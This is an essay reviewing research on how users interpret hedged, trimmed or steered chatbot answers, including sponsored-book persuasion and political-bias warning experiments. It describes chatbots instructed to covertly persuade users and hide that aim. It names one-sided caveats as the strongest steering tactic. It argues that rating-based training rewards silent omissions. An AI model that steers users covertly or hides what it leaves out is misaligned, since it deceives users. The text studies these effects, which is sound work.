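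According to Morris, listeners' suspicion leads bad advisers to give less biased advice and can help identify them. But it also deprives listeners of honest advice from good advisers. Which effect is larger depends on the details, so Morris doesn't conclude that listeners should stop judging their advisers. Some careful wording also preserves information. If most readers know that "the evidence is mixed" is the polite way to write "probably yes," they can translate it back, and only newcomers are misled.

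The result assumes a bias with one known direction, but many users suspect chatbots of leaning left and others suspect them of leaning right. Morris briefly discusses the case where bad advisers may lean either way. If there are only two possible reports, a good adviser can go back to telling the truth. With a wider range of reports, advisers' messages cluster in the middle. A chatbot that adds a caveat to everything, so that neither side can accuse it of belonging to the other, behaves much like these advisers.

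He also assumes that the adviser can't prove what she saw. If she could, her reputation would be a reason to tell the truth, so the theory fits personal judgement better than a published estimate that anyone can look up. Golman (2021), in *Acceptable Discourse*, adds that listeners may attribute an unpopular opinion to the speaker's factual beliefs instead of bad values. An answer that shows its evidence could therefore harm a chatbot's reputation less than one that gives only a conclusion, though neither theory guarantees this.

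### Sources that agree with the reader

Sources can also protect their reputations by telling people what they already believe. In the news model in *Media Bias And Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005), consumers don't know how good an outlet is, so they reasonably take a report that fits their expectations as a sign of quality. Outlets that want to look accurate therefore slant their reports towards what their customers already think.

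Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure that raising the minimum wage costs few jobs, and consults a source that is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60 percent of the time). The reader should expect an excellent source to agree 80 percent of the time and a mediocre one 56 percent of the time. Agreement should therefore raise the reader's probability that the source is excellent from 0.50 to 0.59, while disagreement should lower it from 0.50 to 0.31. An excellent source that disagrees with the reader loses credibility until the reader finds out that it was right.

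The slant can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets, even though nobody here is stupid or partisan. Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less slant when consumers get independent evidence about what happened, and they find that competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it. Independent evidence arrives quickly for a weather forecast, but evidence about the effect of a minimum wage can take years, and economists may still disagree about it when it arrives.

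This reasoning fits the mirroring in Timoneda's audit, but Timoneda did not measure its cause, so reputation is only one possible explanation. It also shows a weakness in judging chatbots by how reasonable they sound. A reader who discounts the chatbot that hedges and trusts the one that agrees is following Bayes' rule, given what they can see, but may still end up trusting the less honest source.

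### Do people draw these inferences?

The theory assumes people who reason well about other people's motives. In the laboratory, many don't reason far enough about silence.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the disclosure theory with human participants. In their game, a sender with private information chooses whether to reveal it, and a receiver then acts on the sender's disclosure or silence.

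When every sender knows how many apples are in the box, from one to five, the theory predicts that only a sender with one apple has no reason to speak, so receivers should guess one whenever they hear nothing. If receivers took silence to mean the average, which is three, senders with four or five would speak up. Silence would then mean one, two or three, with an average of two, so senders with three would speak up as well. That would leave one or two, with an average of 1.5, so senders with two would also speak up.

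Participants' behaviour partly matched the theory, which predicts that senders will reveal nearly everything. Senders revealed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. When Jin and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs, senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers to treat silence more leniently tended to withhold more. So senders withheld information because they had worked out that it would benefit them, not because they were timid or confused.

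Staying silent worked because many receivers were not skeptical enough. Their actions closely matched their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than acted carelessly. Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback.

The experiment involved no AI, and chatbot users might react either less or more strongly to withheld information than its participants did. Receivers could see that the sender had withheld something, as a user can when a chatbot refuses to answer. If people underreact even then, they will probably react still less to an omission they can't see. Chatbot users also get very little feedback that might correct this, since the student with the minimum-wage question will rarely find out what a reply left out. But laboratory participants have no particular grievance against the sender. Someone who already distrusts AI companies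 could easily overreact to a hedge, and Jin and colleagues' results don't rule that out.

### When a broad discount is justified

A reader has good reason to discount a chatbot's answers in general when its hedge probably came from a policy that probably affects its other answers.

A hedge is stronger evidence of a cautious policy when the reader has less reason to expect divided evidence on the question. The earlier example put the chance of divided evidence at 0.4. If the reader already knows that experts disagree and puts it at 0.9, a candid chatbot would very likely hedge too, so one hedge raises the probability of "cautious" only from 0.50 to 0.53. If the matter is nearly settled and the reader puts it at 0.05, one hedge raises the probability of "cautious" to 0.95. After a later hedge on the occasionally sensitive second topic, the probability of divided evidence there would be 0.86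 in the first case and 0.78 in the second, compared with 0.87 for a reader who had seen no earlier hedge.

By this standard, the student should hardly count a hedge about minimum wages and jobs against the chatbot, since economists disagree about the question. A hedge about whether humans are warming the climate is much more revealing, so readers who saw Gemma decline to take a position on climate change had better reason to discount its answers broadly than readers who saw a careful answer about wages.

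Evidence alone can't settle questions of value, so the reader has to judge whether a chatbot without a policy would have offered an opinion. This is harder to guess than how it would answer a factual question, so a hedge is weaker evidence that a policy shaped the answer.

A reader who sees an AI system hedge on abortion can reasonably question its hedges on immigration, but has little reason to question its answers about eggs. The hedge is a reason to doubt the system's plain answers only if the reader thinks the company slants answers as well as hedging. People who dislike being steered may discount answers more than this out of resistance, which Bayes' rule doesn't justify.

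Some broad discounts are mistakes. Five hedged answers to the same question aren't five separate pieces of evidence about the chatbot, because a single rule or gap in the research would produce all of them. It is also a mistake to discount one company's chatbot because of another's disclaimers, unless the reader has reason to think the two companies follow similar rules.

Spillover also requires that the reader learn something new from the guarded answer. A reader who already knows that a company trained its chatbot not to give opinions on abortion learns nothing new about it when it declines to give one, and so has no new reason to doubt its next answer.

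## Do users notice when an answer has been steered or trimmed?

Without being told, most readers don't suspect that an answer has been curated, so they can't discount it. Researchers have tested this directly with AI systems, but mostly with hidden advertising and deliberately partisan chatbots, which differ in important ways from models that developers have trained to be cautious.

### Shopping with a chatbot that has something to sell

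Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Their software picked a random fifth of the books each person saw to be the sponsored ones. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and somebody choosing freely would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

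Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest chatted with one of five leading models, set up in one of four ways. The first listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. The second was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third did the same, but participants were warned beforehand that it would promote some books, and those books were labeled "Sponsored." The fourth was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

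Afterwards, participants reported whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then picked the books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the percentage of a person's picks that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The table gives the average score in each condition.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Detection score (%) |
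|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides its intent | 40.7 | 9.5 |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made little difference to what people chose. When the chatbot was told to persuade them, the share of sponsored choices more than doubled. The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

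The detection score combines whether people noticed bias with whether they could identify what the chatbot was promoting. With the persuasive chatbot, only 22.3 percent of people reported any bias, but 80.1 percent of the books they identified as promoted were sponsored. With the chatbot that hid its intent, the figures were 14.6 and 68.0 percent. Detection failed mostly because few people suspected the chatbot, since those who did usually knew which book it was pushing.

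Even some of those suspicions may have been general wariness. In the neutral chat condition, 37.6 percent of picks were right and the overall score was 3.6 percent, which implies that roughly 10 percent of people reported bias in a chatbot whose wording treated all the books alike. Those reports had some basis, since the chatbot listed the sponsored books first. Compared with that group, hidden persuasion raised reports of bias by about 5 points and sponsored choices by about 14.

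The 35.1 percent in the labelled condition is odd, since everyone in it had read that the chatbot would promote some books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the way the chatbot was arguing. Or some people may not call promotion "bias" when the seller has admitted to it, in which case the score understates what they knew. But the labels didn't change their choices much either, as the fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent was not statistically significant.

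One of the models' methods was hedging, which makes them relevant to guarded answers. The persuasive chatbot praised the sponsored books and attached caveats and warnings to rival books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones. Of the eleven techniques that Salvi and colleagues coded, this uneven hedging was the strongest predictor that a user would choose a sponsored book, followed by perfunctory descriptions of the rivals. When the models had to hide their intent, they mostly gave up the perfunctory descriptions (the gap fell from 42 points to 8) but kept much of the hedging (from 55 to 38).

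The experiment didn't control when the models hedged, so it doesn't prove that hedging caused the shoppers' choices. Hedging might work because a warning that a novel starts slowly seems candid, and to detect the steering, a shopper would have to notice that the sponsored novel came with no such warning. Phan and colleagues found similarly one-sided caveats in chatbots' political writing, where a single user is even less likely to see both the answer with the caveat and the one without it.

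### Seeing the words but missing the motive

People can notice particular wording in an answer without inferring why it is there. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot with no adverts, with unlabelled adverts in its answers, or with adverts and a disclosure. Even with the disclosure, 49 percent noticed no adverts. Participants often noticed that the chatbot was mentioning products but didn't necessarily think of the mentions as advertising.

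The student who asks about the minimum wage could easily do the same with "economists disagree". The student can see the phrase, but nothing about it would make them ask whether a company wanted it there.

Users also rarely report more ordinary kinds of manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to flatter them, favour certain brands and manipulate them in other ways. They could flag anything suspicious, but 80 percent never flagged a manipulative turn. Participants flagged excessive agreement and flattery 4 percent of the time and went along with it 77 percent of the time. They most often flagged the chatbot for implying that it had human feelings or experiences, but did so only 14 percent of the time.

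Flagging takes effort, and somebody busy planning a trip might notice the flattery and carry on. These rates therefore probably underestimate how often people notice, and may be closer to how often they do anything about it.

### Does spotting political bias protect people?

Participants seemed to do better with partisan chatbots. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to versions of GPT-3.5 with hidden liberal instructions, hidden conservative instructions or neither. Participants did two tasks in random order. In one, they discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to leave. In the other, they acted as a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, and the chatbot commented on their plans.

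The biased chatbots influenced people, often against their own party's usual views. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. When asked afterwards whether the model was biased, 54 percent of those who had used a biased one answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes". The chatbot had not influenced these people significantly more or less than those who gave other answers.

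Both results support only limited conclusions. The answers come down to yes or no, so guessing would produce about 54 percent. Fisher and colleagues looked only at bias that people missed, so their analysis does not compare the 54 percent with the share of people who wrongly called the neutral version biased.

The study does not settle whether recognizing the bias reduced its influence. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that recognition was not randomized and that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. A chatbot that happened to argue more forcefully might have both revealed its slant and changed more minds, which would hide any protection that recognition gave. Participants were also asked about bias after the conversation, when those the chatbot had persuaded might have been less willing to call it biased. That would make recognition seem more protective than it was.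 The model is also several generations old.

Later work is mixed on whether suspicion makes people harder to persuade. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people's views of how neutral AI models are did not reliably predict how far a model persuaded them, but the study did not randomly assign those views. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), randomly chosen people saw a message about political bias before they talked to ChatGPT, and the message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

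People may resist steering without recognizing it. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, warnings that popped up during the conversation cut compliance with the chatbot's steering from 71.7 to 53.7 percent, but people who got them did not flag steering noticeably more often. The researchers also cite an earlier shopping experiment in which people who had correctly identified the steering still often chose the promoted option.

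Fisher and colleagues' result is hard to confirm or overturn because experimenters can randomly assign warnings but can't randomly make people notice bias unaided. For now, it is weak evidence that noticing has no effect and somewhat stronger evidence that noticing is not enough to rely on.

### People who went looking for problems

Perhaps users miss steering because they aren't looking for it. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Over 551 conversations, participants chose their own topics and flagged anything they found.

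Participants often failed to find the problems they expected. Their ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness rose overall, whether or not they had found anything wrong. Those who trusted it more at the start were also less likely to flag problems.

The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an account of the same study, reports that many users treated the session as an audit and concluded that the chatbot had passed. They looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with crimes, and were reassured by its professional tone, speed and citations. Subtler faults, such as implicit bias, were easier to miss.

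It is reasonable to trust something more after looking for a fault and finding none, if the search would probably have found a fault that was there. Here it probably wouldn't have. For instance, one user's trick questions would rarely expose mirroring.

The increase in trust among people who did find problems is harder to defend, although someone who expected much worse could fairly be reassured. Tolsdorf and colleagues think it more likely that people judged the chatbot by how useful and capable it seemed, and took its answers to be more deliberate than they are. If they are right, checking a chatbot may raise people's trust simply because they spend more time with it and find it fluent and helpful.

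### When part of the answer is missing

Steering at least leaves something on the page to notice. Trimming leaves a gap, and readers have to know the subject to see it.

*Let Them Down Easy!* compared several ways of withholding an answer. Its 480 participants each put two questions to each of four chatbots, for 3,840 ratings in all. Each chatbot answered one question fully and responded to the other with a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer topic, or partial compliance, which is a vague answer with no sign that anything has been withheld. Most of the questions seemed harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?", but participants imagined asking them for an assigned purpose, either innocent or harmful. The table shows how much lower or higher each type of reply was rated than a full answer on seven-point scales.

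| Reply | Complied with the request | Transparent about what it disclosed | Frustrating | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.34 | −0.94 | +1.11 | −1.21 |
| Refusal with a reason | −3.39 | −1.10 | +2.31 | −2.19 |
| Redirection | −3.13 | −1.77 | +2.27 | −2.25 |
| Flat refusal | −4.18 | −2.63 | +2.85 | −2.98 |

Partial compliance raised people's frustration, and lowered their willingness to come back, by less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

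The transparency ratings are more troubling, because partial compliance scored slightly higher than a refusal with a reason. Users learn from an explained refusal that something is missing and why, while partial compliance conceals both. When the survey asked how transparent the reply seemed in its decisions about what to disclose, a full answer scored 5.35, partial compliance 4.41 and the explained refusal 4.25. Among people who imagined an innocent purpose, partial compliance did clearly better, scoring 0.44 below a full answer, against 0.99 below for the explained refusal. The explained refusal scored slightly higher only among people who imagined a harmful purpose, perhaps because they cared more about the specific details that partial compliance leaves out.

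Participants rated partial compliance as less compliant than a full answer, but the drop was only about a third as large as for a flat refusal. They may have sensed that the chatbot was holding back, or just found the reply vague. They could also judge this more easily than most users can, because each chatbot gave them a complete answer to another question for comparison.

The penalty for refusing may be smaller on a topic like abortion. How well a reply matched people's expectations explained more of their ratings than anything else the study measured. People don't expect a chatbot to refuse to explain how vaccines work, but those who expect it to decline political questions would presumably be less annoyed when it does. The participants were also role-playing, and each exchange was limited to one question and one answer, whereas a real user could ask a vague chatbot for details.

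In other comparisons, people also responded better to refusals that offered something. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Joel Wester and colleagues in which people were less frustrated and more satisfied when a refusal included an offer to discuss something related than when it was only an apology.

In their own experiment, Do and Geyer tested omission within an answer. They gave 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which 43 percent of the claims were false. One group saw the original text, and two others saw it with either the false or the accurate parts highlighted. For a fourth group, Do and Geyer replaced the false parts with "[..]". For a fifth, they made the false parts vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s".

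Highlighting the errors barely changed average trust, which was 3.22 out of 5 for the original and 3.23 with highlighting. Deleting the errors and blurring them each raised it to 3.87. People did not rate the versions with deleted or blurred errors as significantly less complete or less transparent.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that hiding material increases trust, because the hidden material was false. The shortened biographies were more reliable, and participants could check them against Wikipedia. Participants also judged claims about the person more accurately after reading text with the errors deleted or blurred than after reading text with the errors highlighted, so their extra trust was at least partly deserved. Do and Geyer warn that their findings don't apply to flawed or biased systems, and a rule that removed true but awkward facts would be a different case.

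People trusted the version with deletions exactly as much as the blurred one, even though every "[..]" showed them that something had been removed. Visible omissions may do little harm to trust when the remaining text is sound.

### The reward for hiding it

If a developer doesn't want its chatbot to answer fully on some topic and the chatbot refuses openly, users will probably find it frustrating and be less willing to return. If the chatbot leaves things out without saying so and stays pleasant, they will mind much less and may even find it more transparent. Training models on user ratings alone would therefore reward them for hiding their omissions.

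*Let Them Down Easy!* recommends partial compliance, which models seldom use. Its case is stronger for dangerous requests than for contested ones. Someone who wants to know how to break into a network has little claim to a complete answer, and a general reply about network security may suit everyone else. But a student who reads only that a higher minimum wage lifts families out of poverty also needs to know how it might affect jobs. A refusal would at least have sent the student to look elsewhere. User ratings don't capture that difference, because people can't mark an answer down for leaving out something they have never heard of.

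The main risk for the developer is that users find out. In the study by Tang and colleagues, people rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than answers with no adverts. Once they learned about the adverts, they called the practice manipulative, intrusive and less trustworthy.

Participants' behaviour changed less than their opinions. Salvi and colleagues let them keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead, then revealed the sponsorship and let them choose again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, and by 1.2 points (not a significant change) among those who had used the search page. Only about a third had initially kept the book, so the 5-point fall represents roughly one in seven of them. The labels had done little to change people's choices, and the later fall was just as large among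 those who had seen them all along.

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users afterwards that an answer was trimmed. Exposure depends on auditors, journalists and leaks, which are unlikely to reveal a single trimmed answer about wages. A system therefore faces an immediate and fairly certain penalty for refusing openly, but a late one, if any, for silently leaving something out.

### How far the advertising results carry over

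Salvi and colleagues could measure detection because they had chosen at random which books to promote, so they knew which recommendations were steered. Researchers have no equivalent record of which political answers are slanted. A reader who calls an answer about immigration slanted may have detected a slant or may just disagree with the answer. To tell the two apart, researchers first have to decide what an unslanted answer would look like.

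The motives differ too, because a sponsor wants people to choose one particular book, while a developer that mainly wants to avoid complaints has no single answer to push. The 61.2 percent figure therefore shows what leading models can do when told to persuade, not how much influence ordinary caution has.

Models also have political leanings that nobody asked for. *Value Leakage* (2026) finds that when a model's own values shape its choices, the answer the user sees almost never discloses it. Users would then have no label to read, and the company might not know about the slant either.

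Readers also tend to have stronger prior views about politics than about which novel to choose. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with chatbots that used the same accurate facts but framed them differently. One appealed to domestic needs such as education and healthcare and favoured cuts, another favoured increases, and a third was neutral. The framing alone shifted people's preferences on average, which suggests that an answer can steer people without containing anything false. But about a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals resisted the one that favoured increases, with some becoming firmer in their original view.

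They may have spotted the framing or simply disliked the conclusion. The study was exploratory, covered one issue, and lost about a third of its recruits before the end, so the size of the backlash is uncertain. Still, unlike voters, who often have a reason to push back, shoppers in the book experiment had little reason to resist a novel they had never heard of. So low detection in shopping doesn't imply equally low detection in politics, where false alarms could be the bigger problem.

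The advertising results apply best to similarly subtle curation, such as one-sided caveats or facts left out without notice. They are a poor guide to stock disclaimers and refusals, which are far easier to see than a well-placed compliment to a book. None of these experiments tested the question directly by showing people real political answers, with and without the trimming, and asking which ones somebody had shaped.

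## What do people do once they suspect steering?

Few people suspect a chatbot of steering them unless somebody tells them, so researchers who study suspicion usually have to create it by telling people about a motive or a bias. They then see what happens to people's opinions. In two 2026 experiments with chatbots, people who learned such things were harder to persuade and argued more, but they didn't walk away or get very angry.

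### When part of a message becomes a tactic

The best-known account of how people deal with persuasion comes from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) proposed that people learn over time about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. Shoppers use this knowledge to judge the seller as well as the product.

Part of the theory is a "change of meaning", in which people see a message differently once they recognize it as persuasion. A customer might enjoy a shop assistant's compliment on her taste until she hears the next customer get the same one, and then see it as a sales technique. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) describes the same shift in sponsored articles and videos. These can seem genuine and entertaining until people recognize that they are meant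 to persuade, and people may then feel deceived.

The student could reinterpret the sentence "Economists disagree about how minimum wages affect jobs" in the same way. At first the student reads it as a report on economists. If the student later decides that the company put it there to avoid complaints, they will treat it as evidence about the company and no longer know what economists think, even though the sentence may be true.

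Friestad and Wright were writing about advertising and selling, though, and a cautious chatbot isn't selling anything. Readers may not see a stock disclaimer as a tactic. But they have had plenty of practice with careful wording from politicians and press offices, which might be enough to help them recognize it in a chatbot's answer.

Knowing about persuasion tactics doesn't always make people distrustful. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), reports that such knowledge mostly makes people judge marketers' actions less favourably, but that the findings vary considerably. In the four studies reported in *Beyond Skepticism*, using this knowledge could make people find a source more credible. One possible reason is that people who know the usual tricks can tell when a seller isn't using them.

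### Reactance and reassessment

People can discount a message calmly, in line with Bayes' rule. Someone who learns that a restaurant lobby paid for a wage estimate might give it less weight but still believe the parts she could check.

Reactance, by contrast, is resistance to being pushed. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people value the freedom to hold their own opinions and resist when somebody threatens it. Wood and Quinn explain in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) that a warning such as "This message is designed to induce you to change your attitudes" can set off this resistance before people know the topic. Rejecting the message restores their sense of freedom, so the quality of its arguments may matter little. Researchers usually measure reactance as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts.

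Wood and Quinn also describe biased thinking, in which people who expect a message to attack their view may look for flaws in it and for reasons to keep their own. This can take as much effort as an open-minded assessment, but they aim for one conclusion from the start.

Calm reassessment, reactance and biased thinking all make people harder to persuade. Researchers can't tell from a fall in persuasion alone which one caused it, so they also measure anger and counterarguing (thinking up objections).

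Meta-analyses give a rough idea of how strong some of these reactions are. Wood and Quinn pooled experiments that warned people about a coming message, while Eisend and colleagues pooled studies of labels on sponsored content. *Message effects on psychological reactance* covers 33 studies, including many that compared wording that threatens readers' freedom with gentler wording. The table gives the averages in standard deviations, which compare a difference with the usual spread of people's answers. (Where a meta-analysis gave a correlation, r, the table converts it with 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size.)

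| Source | What people saw | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and Quinn | A warning before the message | Agreement with the message | −0.38 |
| Eisend and colleagues | A sponsorship disclosure | Understanding that it aims to persuade | +0.53 |
| | | Resistance | +0.22 |
| | | Credibility | −0.27 |
| | | Opinion of the brand | −0.22 |
| | | Opinion of the source or platform | −0.11 |
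| *Message effects on psychological reactance* | Wording that threatens freedom | Anger | +0.43 |
| | | Negative thoughts | +0.35 |

These estimates come from studies of human persuaders, advertising and other media, so they apply to AI systems only by analogy. The effect on people's opinion of the source or platform is only marginally significant and less than half the size of the effect on credibility, which suggests that readers can doubt a sponsored post without thinking much less of the blogger.

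Wood and Quinn's average comes from 17 studies, 94 percent of which found resistance. In five of the six experiments that varied how much the topic affected participants, the warning produced more resistance among those more affected. Before the message arrived, however, warned people moved towards its position, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations in 20 studies. Wood and Quinn think these people were protecting themselves from feeling gullible if the message later persuaded them.

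Guarded answers rarely tell people what to do, so a hedge about wages seems unlikely to provoke much reactance. A refusal that lectures the user is more likely to. How much that would affect what people believe is less clear. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of health messages covering 10,658 people, notes that earlier studies disagreed about how reactance affects persuasion.

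### An AI label and a statement of intent

People can recognize an advert without thinking about what it is meant to do to them. Eisend and colleagues found that disclosures increased recognition of the advert and understanding of its intent to persuade by about the same amount. In their statistical model, understanding the intent lowered people's opinion of the brand (a standardized effect of −0.33), while recognizing the advert had almost no effect on it (−0.02) but helped people remember the brand. The model assumes this order of cause and effect, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

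By the same logic, telling people that they are talking to an AI should have little effect, and telling them what the AI is trying to do should have more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. Participants read that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation.

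One group saw no label. A second saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label plus a disclosure that said the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted the instructions. The chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to, so it couldn't adapt.

| | No label | AI label | AI label and intent |
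|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Openly disagreed in the chat (%) | 7.1 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| Felt deceived (1–7 scale) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI (%) | 98 | 99 | 99 |

The AI label made no detectable difference to persuasion, and the statistical test ruled out any effect larger than 3.7 points. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8 percent remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information, since nearly everyone in the unlabelled group also knew they were talking to an AI. In the unlabelled group, 29.5 percent falsely remembered seeing a label.

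Disclosing the intent and instructions roughly halved the shift in opinion, and the estimated effect went in the same direction for all 60 policies. Compared with people who saw only the label, those who saw the full disclosure rated the chatbot as more manipulative (by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale) and reported more counterarguing (by 0.49). They also felt about 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale.

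Participants didn't get significantly angrier. Average anger stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 out of 7 in all three groups. It was 0.15 points higher with the full disclosure than with no label, a tiny difference compared with the change in opinions. Participants who saw the disclosure also wrote slightly more messages than those with no label (3.4 on average against 3.0), so they weren't resisting by cutting the conversation short. This looks much more like scrutiny than reactance, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing after the final opinions, so they can't show that it caused the smaller shift.

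Even after reading the instructions, participants judged the chatbot mildly. Their average agreement that it had tried to manipulate them was estimated at about 3.2 out of 7, on the "disagree" side of the scale. They were harder on the campaign, rating its methods as less acceptable and supporting stronger penalties than people who saw only the AI label.

The disclosure also revealed that the AI had been instructed to conceal its aim, and participants may have reacted to the secrecy as much as to the aim itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the disclosure as a whole and can't separate the effects of its parts. A company that openly explains its rule against taking sides on abortion reveals no hidden instruction and no position that it wants users to adopt, so the halving probably overstates how people would react to such a notice.

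The disclosure worked better than Salvi and colleagues' warning and "Sponsored" labels, which did not significantly reduce persuasion. This may be because the disclosure was more specific, naming the exact position and quoting the instructions, or because participants already had opinions about policy to defend, unlike people choosing a novel. No experiment has compared these explanations.

### What this means for Article 50

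Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting data. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, must now make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr based their label on this rule and used an official EU badge.

Their result suggests that a provider could follow the rule conspicuously without making its chatbot less persuasive. The rule may still help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, and the experiment didn't test labels on images or social media posts. The participants were also British, and the policies were ones on which an earlier study had found chatbots especially persuasive.

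Identity labels matter even less for curated answers. The student with the minimum-wage question already knows that the chatbot is an AI, and an identity label would not show whether a company rule shaped its sentence about economists disagreeing.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that regulators borrow from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require adverts to name their sponsor and explain how any personal data was used to target people. A similar rule for persuasive chatbots would require companies to disclose the chatbots' purpose and instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit, since a company could misdescribe its chatbot.

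This would be easier to apply to a campaign's chatbot than to a general-purpose one, because a campaign has one position to declare, while a general-purpose chatbot may have many rules that apply only to some topics. Users would need to know which rule affected their answer, and a general statement that the company has policies might be no more useful than the AI label.

### A warning that the chatbot favours the other party

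In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison warned people about political bias rather than about an intent to persuade. Their 2,144 US participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each then had a three-round conversation with a version of ChatGPT instructed to argue for the economists' view persuasively but truthfully.

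Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read a stronger version that added details about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned about his donations to Democrats and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump.

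Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the milder warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, 28 percent less than with no warning (margin of error 16 to 40 percent). The share who abandoned the belief entirely dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. The effect of the stronger warning did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

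A fourth group read a general caution that no AI system can be perfectly neutral and that they should not treat its responses as definitive on contested issues. The caution had no detectable effect on persuasion. It resembles the stock disclaimers that chatbots add to sensitive answers, although participants read it before the conversation. It included no direction of bias, so readers had no particular reason to doubt the economists' side.

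DiGiuseppe and Robison also examined what participants wrote. After the stronger warning, people wrote more and argued more, with little sign that they became more dismissive. If distrust had led them to save effort by ignoring the chatbot's arguments, they would have written less or brushed it off. An AI judge compared pairs of transcripts and picked the more argumentative participant in each, then did the same for dismissiveness. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons per trait.

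DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as partisan reasoning, in which people defend their side against a source they associate with the other one. But it would also be sensible to question a source more closely after hearing that it is biased. The amount of arguing doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to know whether suspicious people objected mainly to weak claims or to strong and weak ones alike.

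DiGiuseppe and Robison showed that people can discount a source for a slant they haven't seen. They told Republicans and Democrats opposite things about the same model, and both groups became harder to persuade. This resistance also kept participants further from the view most economists hold. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, similar resistance protected people from a one-sided case for a randomly assigned policy.

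The stronger warning affected views of the conversation more than views of chatbots in general. It lowered ratings of ChatGPT's persuasiveness by 0.31 standard deviations, willingness to use it again to challenge one's own opinions by 0.20, and general trust in chatbots to give reliable information by 0.10. The drop in general trust isn't clear evidence that distrust spread from one answer to chatbots in general, because the warning itself was about "large language models like ChatGPT".

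### When the news is that a person used AI

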